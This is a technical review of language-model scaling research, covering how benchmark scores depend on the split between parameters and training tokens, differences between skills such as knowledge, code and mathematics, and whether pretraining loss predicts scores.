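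Suppose that γ is 0.3 and the best ratio for some benchmark is 20 tokens per parameter. Then K is 20% higher at a ratio of 160 than at 20. If a model trained at the best ratio scores 50%, a model trained with the same compute at 160 scores about 43.5%, and its developer would need 1.84 times the compute to reach 50%. If the best ratio were 160 instead, the two scores would be swapped. If it were about 57, halfway between 20 and 160 on a logarithmic scale, the models would score the same even though the split still affects scores. Comparing only two ratios at equal compute can therefore miss the effect entirely.

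The two-input law works across ratios, with a held-out error of 1.8 points, but this figure isn't enough to tell how much the law improves on using compute alone. Measuring the improvement would require fitting the compute-only curve to the same runs at all five ratios and testing it on the same held-out models. The main text of the paper doesn't report this baseline. The fixed-ratio law's 2.0-point error can't replace it because that error comes from a different set of held-out runs.

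The baseline is especially important because fitting Krajewski and colleagues' law means assuming that the split matters. No positive values of A, B, α and β make the law depend on compute alone, so the fitted constants can't be used to test that assumption. The S-shaped law with separate coefficients for log N and log D can turn out to depend on compute alone.

Krajewski and colleagues' experiments also covered a limited range. Their largest run used about a fifteenth of Gopher's compute, and their highest ratio of training tokens to parameters was 160, far below Llama 3 8B's 1,875. They tested only dense models trained with one recipe, before any fine-tuning, and warn that the exponents may depend on the recipe.

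### Predicting scores directly or through loss

Krajewski and colleagues also compared their direct law with two-stage forecasts like those of Gadre and colleagues. For the two-stage forecasts, they predicted loss from compute and then converted it into accuracy with either a straight line or an S-shaped curve. They again fitted every method to runs with at most 6 × 10^21 operations and tested it on larger runs.

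| Method | Mean absolute error (percentage points) | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Direct, six-constant curve | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two-stage, straight line | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two-stage, S-shaped curve | 4.7 | 6.4% |

The direct law's average error was about a third of that of either two-stage method. These averages probably cover only five of the twelve benchmarks, since the figures for the direct methods match the averages for ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. All five are multiple-choice tests, so the result may not hold for mathematics or programming.

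Krajewski and colleagues blame compounding errors, because a small mistake in the predicted loss becomes a larger one when the forecaster converts it into a score. They add that the two-stage methods often fit the training runs better and still extrapolate worse. But in their own figures, the direct power law explains more of the variance in the runs used for fitting, with an average of 98.6%, compared with 97.4% for the two-stage method with an S-shaped curve and 94.3% for the one with a straight line. So part of the problem may be that these two conversion curves have the wrong shape, which a better curve could fix.

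The comparison also doesn't test a possible advantage of the two-stage method, which can predict loss from model size and training tokens separately and so adjust for an unusual split. Here both methods used only total compute. The results are a good reason to prefer the direct law for a developer who always uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters, but they don't show which method is better for comparing models with different ratios.

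### Models of the same size can also differ in shape

N and D do not fully determine the score either. Models with the same number of parameters can have many narrow layers or a few wide ones. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, 3 to 80 layers and widths from 256 to 3,072. They trained every model on 350 billion tokens of the same text and saved a copy every 2 billion tokens. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, which avoids comparing models partway through a falling schedule.

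Three of the models have about a billion parameters each, arranged as 8 layers of width 2,560, 18 layers of width 1,792 and 36 layers of width 1,280. Their parameter counts, training tokens and compute are almost the same, but average accuracy on a set of benchmarks that includes MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag rose with the number of layers. McLeish and colleagues saw a similar pattern among the smaller and larger models, and on many of the individual benchmarks.

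The deeper models also had lower loss for the same number of operations, but they took longer to train. When the researchers measured the budget in hours of processor time instead of operations, wider models tended to do better. They think this is partly because of how they divided the work between processors. The best shape for a fixed amount of processor time may therefore differ from the best shape at equal C.

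Estimates of the best split also depend on which models they use. McLeish and colleagues applied one of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods to all of their own main runs and found that the best model size grows as C^0.46, where C is training compute. This keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters nearly constant. When they used only the copies saved after 120 billion tokens, the exponent rose to 0.80. With that exponent, the best ratio would fall to a quarter of its value with each tenfold increase in compute. Whether a model counts as overtrained can therefore depend on how someone estimated the best split.

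Gopher and Chinchilla also differ in shape. Both have 80 layers, but Gopher's are 16,384 wide and Chinchilla's are 8,192, so Chinchilla is deeper relative to its width. If the pattern in the Gemstones models holds for models over thirty times larger, some of Chinchilla's advantage comes from its shape. In Krajewski and colleagues' models, width is always 128 times the number of layers, so the models with more tokens per parameter are not also deeper relative to their width.

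## Do knowledge, mathematics and code favour different splits?

Factual knowledge and code probably have different best splits between model size and training tokens. For mathematics and other kinds of reasoning, the studies contradict each other. Chinchilla's uneven gains over Gopher showed that changing the split can matter more on some benchmarks than on others. If skills also have different best splits, a larger model can score higher on one test while a smaller model trained with the same compute on more tokens scores higher on another. A forecaster who used compute alone could then not predict which model would score higher on a given test, or by how much.

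### Meta's experiments on factual knowledge and code

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested this directly at Meta. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations. At each budget, they varied the split to find the model size that did best on each of 19 datasets.

The knowledge datasets come from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD and MMLU. SQuAD normally supplies a passage containing the answer, but the researchers removed it so models had to answer from memory. They kept only the MMLU subjects that mainly need prior knowledge, such as virology and world religions. The code datasets include HumanEval, MBPP (short programming tasks), CrossCodeEval (completing code that depends on other files) and SWE-bench (fixing reported problems in real software).

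The researchers measured the average error in predicting the tokens of the correct answer (its negative log-likelihood), rather than marking answers right or wrong. This also works for small models that would fail almost every programming task. At each compute budget, they fitted a parabola to this error as a function of model size and took its lowest point as the best size. They had tried a formula with separate power-law terms for parameters and training tokens, like Chinchilla's, but it fitted the datasets poorly.

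They call a skill capacity-hungry if its best split has more parameters than the best split for general text at the same budget, and data-hungry if its best split has more tokens. Every knowledge dataset was capacity-hungry and every code dataset was data-hungry. The best split for knowledge differed most from the best split for general text at the lower budgets.

Roberts and colleagues formed their hypothesis on nine of the datasets and then checked it on the other ten. Overlap between the two groups weakens this check. All four knowledge sources appear in both groups, though with different questions, and the first group includes a translation into other programming languages of HumanEval, which is in the second. Both groups also use the same trained models. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of particular questions, but it may not extend to other kinds of knowledge or code.

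The split for general text came from the scaling law that Meta fitted for Llama 3, using validation text it hasn't released. This makes it uncertain how far each skill's split is from the one for general text. It doesn't affect the gap between knowledge and code, since both are compared with the same general-text split.

Chinchilla's 14-point gain over the larger Gopher on TriviaQA is compatible with the finding that factual knowledge benefits more from added parameters than other skills do. Gopher was trained on only 1.1 tokens per parameter, which can be too few even for a skill whose optimal ratio is below average.

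### Does the mixture of training text explain the difference?

Code might seem to need more data only because the training text contained less of it. About 58% of the documents in Roberts and colleagues' standard mixture were rich in facts, and 20% contained code. A model has to train on more text to see enough of a rare subject.

The Chinchilla loss law can show how large this effect might be. Suppose only a share p of the D training tokens helps with a skill. The token term then becomes B/(pD)^β, and the best model size at a fixed compute budget is proportional to p^(β/(α+β)), or about p^0.51 with the refitted constants. Quadrupling the share of useful text would roughly double the best model size.

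To test the effect of the mixture, the researchers made nine more mixtures and trained 16 models on each, all with 6 × 10^18 operations. Four varied the share of knowledge from 22% to 85%, and five varied the share of code from 11% to over 80%. A larger share of relevant text lowered the error on a skill and moved its best split towards more parameters, consistent with the calculation. The pattern was clear for code and noisier for knowledge. Adding code to the mixture could reduce the error on code more than moving up to the next compute budget did.

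But the mixture explains only part of the difference. With equal shares of relevant text (for example, 40% knowledge in one mixture and 40% code in another), the best model size was still larger for knowledge than for code. It also grew faster for knowledge as the share of relevant text increased. Roberts and colleagues suspect that facts are harder to compress than code.

Equal shares may not contain equal amounts of useful text, because a document rich in facts also contains much that isn't on any quiz. But this should make knowledge appear to need more data than it does, so it can't explain why knowledge appears to need larger models.

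Code benchmarks also differ from one another. The best model size was larger for benchmarks that cover many programming languages than for those that use only Python, perhaps because the rarer languages are harder to learn from so little text. The researchers noticed this late and couldn't test it properly on held-out datasets.

A more serious limitation is that all the experiments with new mixtures used the smallest budget. For general text, the refitted Chinchilla law predicts that the best model at that budget has only about 200 million parameters. Repeating the experiments at the larger budgets would have required training well over 1,000 more models.

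### How much does the best model size change?

Roberts and colleagues also measured how much the best model size changes when loss is measured on FineWeb (web pages), FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) or The Stack (computer code). With the standard training mixture, the best sizes for the three collections differed by more than 30% at the smallest budget and by more than 10% at each of the three largest budgets.

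The difference reached almost 50% with some other mixtures, but the paper describes this figure inconsistently. Its results section gives it as the gap between validation texts at some mixtures, and its introduction as the change in the best size for a single skill as the mixture varies.

Either way, the effect on a well-balanced model is small. At a fixed budget, 50% more parameters means a third fewer tokens, but loss is nearly flat around the best split. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, missing the best size by 50% is equivalent to losing about 6% of the compute, and missing it by 10% to losing about 0.3%. These figures are for general text, and a single skill could be more sensitive to the split.

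The difference matters more for heavily overtrained models. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the best size for general text at the same compute is 81 billion parameters. Suppose the best size is 99 billion for knowledge and 66 billion for code, a gap of 50%, and the law's exponents are the same for both. The small model then uses 7.3 times as much compute as an optimally sized model would need to match its knowledge, but only 4.2 times as much as one would need to match its code. If the gap is 10%, these multiples become 5.9 and 5.2. Compute-only forecasts would therefore overestimate small models' factual knowledge in particular, by an amount that depends on whether the gap keeps shrinking at larger budgets.

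A developer who chooses a model size by its loss on one collection of text favours some skills, perhaps unintentionally. As Roberts and colleagues added code to the training mixture, loss rose on both FineWeb collections and fell on The Stack. None of the three collections represented a balance of knowledge and code. They could make the best model sizes for knowledge and code coincide by using about 2.1 times as much code as knowledge data, compared with a third as much in the standard mixture. They didn't find that this produced a better model overall.

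### Public models give conflicting answers

Two statistical studies have estimated the best splits for different skills from the scores of public models. *Sloth* (Polo and colleagues) and *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) both model latent skills with separate coefficients for log N, log D and their product. The papers share five authors and use overlapping datasets, but their results differ on which skills need parameters and which need tokens.

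The table gives their best splits at about 10^21 operations, a budget that is also within the range of Roberts and colleagues' experiments.

| Study and skill | Main benchmarks | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polo and colleagues, "Reasoning" | GSM8K, MATH, BBH, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MuSR | 0.93 | 0.18 | 190 |
| Polo and colleagues, "Knowledge" | ARC, HellaSwag, Winogrande | 0.16 | 1.04 | 6,500 |
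| Polo and colleagues, "Instruction Following" | IFEval | 0.16 | 1.04 | 6,500 |
| Cai and colleagues, mathematics | MATH | 0.07 | 2.39 | 34,000 |
| Cai and colleagues, common sense | HellaSwag | 1.12 | 0.15 | 130 |
| Cai and colleagues, logic and language | BBH | 1.12 | 0.15 | 130 |
| Cai and colleagues, instruction following | IFEval | 0.26 | 0.63 | 2,400 |

MATH here means the hardest level of a collection of competition problems. BBH consists of difficult logic and language puzzles from BIG-Bench, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. MuSR tests reasoning about short stories, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as using a word a certain number of times.

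In both studies, BBH favours a larger model. Their results differ for mathematics, which Polo and colleagues include in a skill that favours size, but which Cai and colleagues find favours tokens. The results for HellaSwag differ in the opposite direction. Polo and colleagues find that "Knowledge" responds strongly to both size and tokens, whereas "Reasoning" depends mainly on size.

Cai and colleagues write that their results match those of Roberts and colleagues, with knowledge questions favouring parameters and reasoning favouring tokens. This is only partly convincing, because the match depends on calling BBH a question-answering benchmark, and they describe it elsewhere as a test of multi-step logical reasoning. The label has some basis, since they find that the skill behind BBH also affects MMLU and GPQA, which need a lot of knowledge. But if BBH were classified as reasoning, the same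 result would be evidence against Roberts and colleagues.

### Most of the best splits are at the edge of the data

The splits in the table are also much less precise than they look. Most are simply the most extreme that the researchers allowed. The reason is the form of the law:

skill = a + b1 log N + b2 log D + b3 (log N)(log D)

At a fixed budget, log N + log D equals log(C/6), which can be written as c. Substituting c − log N for log D gives

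skill = (a + b2 c) + (b1 − b2 + b3 c) log N − b3 (log N)²

If b3 is zero or negative, this is a straight line or a valley in log N, so the best split is always at one end of the allowed range. Only a positive b3 gives a hump, whose top is where

log(D/N) = (b2 − b1)/b3

If a skill's score rises and then falls as tokens per parameter increase at a fixed compute budget, the peak is at the same ratio for every budget, because the budget no longer appears in the formula. The peak can still be outside the allowed range of ratios, in which case the best allowed split is at the edge of that range.

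Both studies limit N and D to values covered by their data. Cai and colleagues allow 0.07 to 180 billion parameters and 0.15 to 15 trillion tokens. Polo and colleagues allow 0.16 to 72 billion parameters and 0.18 to 15 trillion tokens. Cai and colleagues list 40 best splits, one for each of four skills at ten budgets, and 34 of them are at one of these limits. Polo and colleagues list 18, of which 16 are at a limit. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such results are boundary solutions.

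All the exceptions are for instruction following. Cai and colleagues estimate coefficients of 0.190 for size, 0.324 for tokens and 0.154 for their product, using natural logarithms of billions of parameters and trillions of tokens. For a fixed amount of compute, the best split is where the logarithm of the ratio of tokens to parameters is (0.324 − 0.190)/0.154 = 0.87. That is a ratio of about 2.4 trillion tokens per billion parameters, or 2,400 tokens per parameter. The listed splits stay at this ratio from 2.5 × 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^23 operations. Polo and colleagues' equivalent is about 10,800, so the two studies differ by a factor of 4.5 on the one skill for which both find a best ratio.

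For the other three skills, Cai and colleagues' coefficients don't give a believable best ratio:

- For MATH, the top of the hump is at about 500 million tokens per parameter.
- For BBH, it is at about one token per million parameters.
- For HellaSwag, the product has a negative coefficient, so there is no hump.

The coefficients on the product for MATH and BBH are also too close to zero, given their standard errors, to tell whether a hump exists.

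The boundary solutions therefore give only a direction. The table's best split for mathematics is a model with 70 million parameters trained on 2.39 trillion tokens. At four times the budget, Cai and colleagues' best model for mathematics is the same size but is trained on 9.5 trillion tokens. A model this small is unlikely to solve difficult competition problems, and the result mainly reflects extending a straight line as far as the data allow.

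Even so, the direction can matter a lot. At 10^21 operations, going from the largest model that Cai and colleagues allow (1.12 billion parameters) to the smallest (0.07 billion) raises mathematical skill by about 0.9 and lowers common-sense skill by about 1.2. These figures are in standard deviations of the differences between model families, so the predicted effect of the split is about as large as the effect of switching to a typical better or worse family.

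The Chinchilla form has the opposite bias. It adds a term that falls with N to one that falls with D, so it always has a best split between the extremes, as does Krajewski and colleagues' law for benchmark scores. Whether an analyst finds a best ratio for a skill can therefore depend on the formula as much as on the models. Roberts and colleagues' parabolas are more flexible because their lowest point can fall outside the tested range. This happened with SWE-bench at the two lowest budgets, where the best model appeared to be smaller than any they had trained, so they left it out of their averages.

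### Why do the studies disagree?

Part of the conflict arises only because the two studies use "knowledge" differently. Roberts and colleagues use it for facts that a model remembers, while Polo and colleagues use it for a skill inferred from school science and common-sense tests. Polo and colleagues include no benchmark like TriviaQA, and MMLU, which Roberts and colleagues use to measure knowledge, falls mainly under their "Reasoning" skill. Both studies find that MMLU favours larger models, even though they label it differently.

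The two studies conflict over code even if the skills are renamed. Polo and colleagues find that "Reasoning" is by far the best predictor of HumanEval scores, which implies that programming depends mainly on model size. Roberts and colleagues find that HumanEval scores depend more on training tokens. Polo and colleagues' evidence, which comes from public models, is indirect because they didn't include HumanEval when they estimated the effects of size and tokens.

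The disagreement about MATH may come from the number of skills in each model. Polo and colleagues interpret a version with three skills, none of which is specific to mathematics. Five of the seven main benchmarks behind their "Reasoning" skill are not purely mathematical. If those five favour size and the two mathematical ones favour tokens, the combined skill could still favour size. Cai and colleagues use four skills and can separate MATH from BBH. Their result for BBH is weak, though, because the coefficient for size exceeds the one for tokens by 0.21, and the two coefficients have standard errors of 0.11 and 0.15.

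This can't explain HellaSwag, which is prominent in a common-sense skill in both studies. A more likely reason is how the studies handle differences between model families. Polo and colleagues give each family its own constant, fitted freely to the data. The constant absorbs anything the family's models share, so the effects of size and tokens have to be estimated by comparing models within families. These comparisons provide little information about the effect of tokens, because developers often train every size in a family on the same number of tokens.

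Cai and colleagues instead treat the constants as random draws from a normal distribution that doesn't depend on N or D. This lets them learn from comparisons between families as well, which they need because their 285 models come from 170 families. But anything else that changed as training sets grew can then look like an effect of tokens. If developers of recent models used more tokens and also replaced some ordinary web text with mathematics, more tokens would seem to help with MATH and do little for HellaSwag, which is the pattern Cai and colleagues found. This is a guess, but it would explain the disagreement on both benchmarks.

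The different measures of success probably matter less. Roberts and colleagues use the likelihood of the correct answer, while the studies of public models use accuracy. If accuracy always rises when likelihood rises, the same split is best for both. Converting likelihood to accuracy can then only make the differences around that split look larger or smaller. Roberts and colleagues suggest that accuracy could be more sensitive to the split than likelihood at large compute budgets.

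The exception is when models that assign the same likelihood to the reference answer differ in accuracy. This is plausible for programming, where a model can write a correct program that looks nothing like the reference solution. Roberts and colleagues show only that predicting the text of correct code favours more training tokens over a larger model, which may not be true of writing code that works.

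The studies also cover different ratios of tokens to parameters. At 10^21 operations, the refitted Chinchilla law puts the best split for general text at 2.8 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens, or about 22 tokens per parameter. Both statistical studies exclude token counts this low, and the lowest ratios they allow at this budget are about 130 and 190, so even the splits they describe as favouring size are overtrained. Roberts and colleagues compare skills near the best split for general text, while the other two studies mostly compare them at much higher ratios. A skill could benefit from more tokens at 20 tokens per parameter but from more parameters at 1,000.

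### Does mathematics behave like code?

Roberts and colleagues used code as a stand-in for reasoning because reasoning is hard to define, and they warn that other kinds of reasoning may behave differently. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test with mathematics in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Adding experts increases total parameters but barely changes the compute per token, as long as each token still uses the same number of experts.

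The researchers trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, with each token using 2 to 16 of them. All the models in the main experiments trained on the same 125 billion tokens, including 32 billion from mathematical texts. Models with the same network width and the same number of experts per token also had the same training compute, as usually estimated from active parameters. Any difference in their scores came from the total number of parameters.

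Nakamura and colleagues found that scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag rose steadily as models were given more experts. Scores on GSM8K and its variant GSM-Plus rose and then fell, even though the training loss kept improving. These mathematics scores peaked at about 20 tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for this training set. The decline was clearest in models that used more parameters per token, while extra experts still helped with mathematics in models that used few. The same pattern appeared on HumanEval and MBPP when they trained another set of models mostly on Python code.

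These results fit Roberts and colleagues' finding that factual recall benefits from more parameters and code needs more text. The results hold for accuracy as well as for the likelihood of the answer. They also agree with Cai and colleagues' results for MATH and HellaSwag, and contradict Polo and colleagues on both benchmarks.

But the main experiments never varied the number of tokens. Nakamura and colleagues call reasoning data-hungry because adding parameters eventually hurt it, and they suggest that each expert is then trained on too little text. They didn't check whether more text would fix the problem, and they acknowledge that a larger training set could raise the best number of experts. A dense model may also behave differently, since it uses its extra parameters on every token. At the same ratio of tokens to total parameters, models that used more experts per token were better at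 mathematics. A single parameter count N therefore can't describe how model size affects reasoning, because increasing the parameters used on each token helps, while increasing the total can hurt.

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, isolated multi-step inference in a more artificial experiment. They trained small models only on facts of the form "A is the father of B", then asked for facts that the models hadn't seen but could deduce by combining others, such as who is whose grandfather. Each question had ten options. One set of about 310,000 facts, on 14,505 people, places and other things, came from Freebase, a public database. The researchers generated the other sets from random logical rules.

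With long training, as models got larger, the error on the unseen facts first fell and then rose, while the error on the training facts kept falling. The smallest model that could reach the best result grew with the number of facts and the complexity of the rules. In models of the best size, each parameter supported at most about 0.008 bits of the information needed for this kind of reasoning, far less than the memorised information a parameter can hold.

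We can learn little about equal-compute comparisons from this result, though it looks like more evidence that reasoning doesn't need many parameters. Wang and colleagues found that larger models could match the best result if training stopped early enough, and that larger models did better when training was short. Long training also meant repeating the same facts. At 1,024 facts per step, 10,000 steps would go through a set the size of the Freebase one about 33 times. Overfitting caused the decline in large models, and increasing D by repeating data isn't equivalent to increasing it with new text.

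Larger models do solve harder problems when compute isn't held constant. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares five sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a family of models trained to reason step by step, on more than 4,000 problems each. The size and difficulty of the problems the models could solve grew as a power law in the number of parameters. But larger models usually take more compute to train, so this result is compatible with the compute-only assumption and with either view of what reasoning needs.

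Existing data could settle some of these disagreements. Krajewski and colleagues' five models with almost equal compute have between 10 and 168 tokens per parameter, and their public scores include TriviaQA, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. If Roberts and colleagues' result also applies to accuracy, the best number of tokens per parameter should be lower for TriviaQA than for HumanEval. If the trends that Cai and colleagues found at higher ratios also hold for these models, GSM8K scores should rise with tokens per parameter and HellaSwag scores should fall. Polo and colleagues' results imply the opposite for both benchmarks.

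## Does pretraining loss capture both effects in one number?

Pretraining loss probably captures most of the effect of model size and training tokens on benchmark scores, but not all of it. Some researchers go further and argue that N and D have separate effects on loss, as in the Chinchilla law, but that loss alone then determines every score:

score on benchmark i = f_i(L(N, D))

If pretraining loss captures both effects, the score on benchmark i is f_i(L), where L is the pretraining loss and f_i is a curve that rises as loss falls. Each benchmark has its own curve, so Chinchilla's uneven gains over Gopher are consistent with this view.

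The refitted Chinchilla law predicts a loss of 2.022 for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. An 80-billion-parameter model would reach the same loss with about 330 billion tokens and 22% of the compute. If scores depend only on compute, the larger model scores lower on every benchmark. If they depend only on loss, the two models tie on every benchmark. If Roberts and colleagues are right that factual recall benefits more from parameters and code more from tokens, the larger model is better at recalling facts and the smaller one is better at code.

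### Du and colleagues' experiments

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct support for the loss view in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with the same basic design and tokenizer on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models were a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens (about 2,000 tokens per parameter), a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion (about 500), and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 2.5 trillion (about 78). They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on TriviaQA, HellaSwag, RACE, Winogrande, MMLU, GSM8K and a Chinese counterpart of each.

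Plotted against loss, the scores of all three models fell on the same curve for each benchmark. The rank correlation between score and loss was −0.996 on both TriviaQA and HellaSwag, where −1 would mean that every fall in loss came with a higher score. The correlation was weaker on MMLU (−0.80), partly because all three models stayed near chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Scores on GSM8K and the Chinese counterparts of MMLU and GSM8K started to rise at about the same loss.

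When Du and colleagues plotted scores against compute instead, the three models followed different curves on most benchmarks. This is evidence against the compute-only assumption, but the comparison is unfair to the largest model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model finished training after about 2.7 × 10^22 operations. The 32-billion-parameter model had used that much compute after 141 billion tokens, less than 6% of the way through its training schedule. It would probably have scored higher at that point if its schedule had been planned for 141 billion tokens.

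The researchers avoided this problem by training 28 smaller models, each of which completed its own schedule. These had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, with about 5 to 1,700 tokens per parameter. Again, models with the same loss had similar scores. But none of the 28 did much better than chance on MMLU, GSM8K or their Chinese counterparts, so the evidence for these harder tests comes only from the three main models.

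Du and colleagues also checked Meta's first LLaMA models, reading losses and scores for six benchmarks from the graphs in Meta's paper. Most points for the four model sizes followed a single trend. The 65-billion-parameter model scored lower than smaller models with the same loss while its loss was above 1.8, which was only in the first 10% of training. Du and colleagues suggest that Meta may have smoothed its graphs, which would distort the earliest points most. If the gap is real, a large model trained on little text can score worse than expected from its loss.

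### One loss means one best split for every benchmark

If loss determines scores, all benchmarks share the same equal-score curves. On a plot of log N against log D, all models on the curve where loss is 2.0 tie on TriviaQA, GSM8K and every other benchmark. The split of a compute budget between N and D that gives the lowest loss must then give the highest score on every benchmark. One model also can't beat another on TriviaQA and lose to it on HumanEval, except by chance.

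Analysts can test this without finding the best split. They can measure how much a small percentage increase in parameters raises a score, then divide by the effect of the same percentage increase in tokens. The slope of f_i cancels out, which leaves

(αA/N^α) / (βB/D^β)

under the Chinchilla law. This ratio depends on N and D but is the same for every benchmark. The compute-only assumption is stricter because it requires the ratio to be 1 for every model. Under the refitted law, the ratio is 1 at the best split but about 5 for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

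Roberts and colleagues' finding that knowledge and code have different best splits therefore contradicts the idea that a single loss determines every score. It conflicts less clearly with Du and colleagues' data. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the best size at 7.2 × 10^23 operations is 81 billion parameters for general text and 99 billion for knowledge. If the exponents are the same, the 80-billion-parameter model trained on 330 billion tokens has a loss on factual answers only about 0.014 lower than that of the 8-billion-parameter model.

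That difference is equivalent to about 45% more compute, but it would be hard to see on Du and colleagues' plots, which cover a range of loss more than ten times as wide. They relied on overall correlations and on how closely the points overlapped, and neither rules out a small effect of model size at a given loss. They also had no code benchmark, so they couldn't test the contrast Roberts and colleagues found.

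Skills can have different best splits if each has its own loss. As Du and colleagues point out, a model's chance of giving the right answer depends on its loss on that answer, while pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text. Two models can have the same average even if one predicts code better and the other predicts encyclopedia articles better. Replacing L with L_i, the loss on the correct answers to benchmark i, allows each benchmark to have its own constants and best split. This leaves only the claim that models with the same L_i get the same score on benchmark i. Roberts and colleagues measured this kind of loss, so their results don't contradict that claim.

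### Two-stage forecasts

Forecasters already predict a model's loss on a specific benchmark and then convert that loss into a score. Meta did this for its largest Llama 3 model. It took the best small model at each compute budget up to 10^22 operations and fitted a straight line relating training compute to the loss on the benchmark's correct answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating this loss to accuracy, adding Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute but on different text and with a different tokenizer.

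On ARC-Challenge, Meta's forecast was only slightly below the final model's score, even though that model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs. The forecast used compute as its only input, but its success doesn't support the compute-only assumption, because the small models and the final model were all close to the best split between model size (N) and training tokens (D), where compute determines both. The same line would probably predict too low a loss for Llama 3 8B, because that model is heavily overtrained.

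Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, adapted the method to overtrained models by using N and D as separate inputs. They trained 16 "ladder" models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. They fitted the Chinchilla form to each benchmark's loss, then fitted an S-shaped curve to convert loss into accuracy. They used these fits to predict the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder models took less than 1% of the two larger models' combined compute.

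The forecasts were within two percentage points for both targets on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa (questions about social situations). The average error over eight benchmarks was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger one.

Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting the loss from compute alone. The table gives the prediction errors as percentages of the true loss.

| Benchmark | 7B, from N and D | 7B, from compute | 13B, from N and D | 13B, from compute |
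|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Social IQa | 4.3 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7 | 12.5 | 18.5 | 18.8 |
| PIQA | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3 | 5.3 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| Average | 5.2 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 5.9 |

The law in compute alone has the lower average error for both target models, although it fitted the ladder models less well on every benchmark. Its advantage comes almost entirely from the two ARC tests, where the law with N and D predicted too high a loss. A law in compute alone ignores the fact that heavy overtraining raises the loss at a given compute, so it tends to predict lower losses for models like these and may have corrected the error by accident. Bhagia and colleagues give more weight to MMLU and HellaSwag, which have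 far more questions and less noise, and N and D are clearly better inputs for both. But two target models with similar ratios of D to N are too few to establish which law predicts better.

The second stage is a better test of whether loss captures the effects of N and D. For each benchmark, results from about 1,400 saved copies of the ladder models fell close to a single S-shaped curve relating loss to accuracy, whatever the models' size and number of training tokens. Given the two targets' actual losses, these curves predicted their accuracy with average relative errors of 3.7% and 3.5%. So N and D seem to add little to the prediction once the loss on a benchmark's own answers is known.

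The researchers got mixed results when they instead used a general loss, measured on C4 web text. The relative error in the 13-billion-parameter model's predicted accuracy rose from 0.7% to 5.0% on MMLU and from 2.5% to 5.7% on HellaSwag, but fell from 11.4% to 1.9% on ARC-Easy. They suggest that C4 may resemble some of the benchmarks, and recommend benchmark-specific losses as safer for new kinds of tasks.

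They also tried to predict accuracy directly from N and D, and the average error was over 30 points. Krajewski and colleagues, by contrast, found that direct forecasts were more accurate than two-stage ones. An error of over 30 points suggests that the direct fit failed, so it isn't strong evidence against direct forecasts in general.

### Models with the same loss but different abilities

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) provide the clearest early evidence that model size matters beyond its effect on loss, in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text from three sources: a random grammar, a simple statistical process with hidden states, and an existing language model with a reduced vocabulary. Because they knew how the text was generated, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and compare models that had almost reached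 it.

They froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations to measure what it had learned. Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on the three kinds of text. Longer training also helped after the loss had stopped improving. The researchers attribute this to flatness, meaning that small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. They argue that random noise in training pushes models towards flat solutions, and that larger models have flatter ones available.

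These results may not apply to ordinary language models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the lowest possible loss on real text would take too much compute. One of their models came within 0.008 of the minimum for its data, but by the refitted Chinchilla law, even the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 is about 0.075 above the minimum for real text. Du and colleagues add that these experiments trained a classifier for each task, whereas benchmarks usually test language models by prompting alone.

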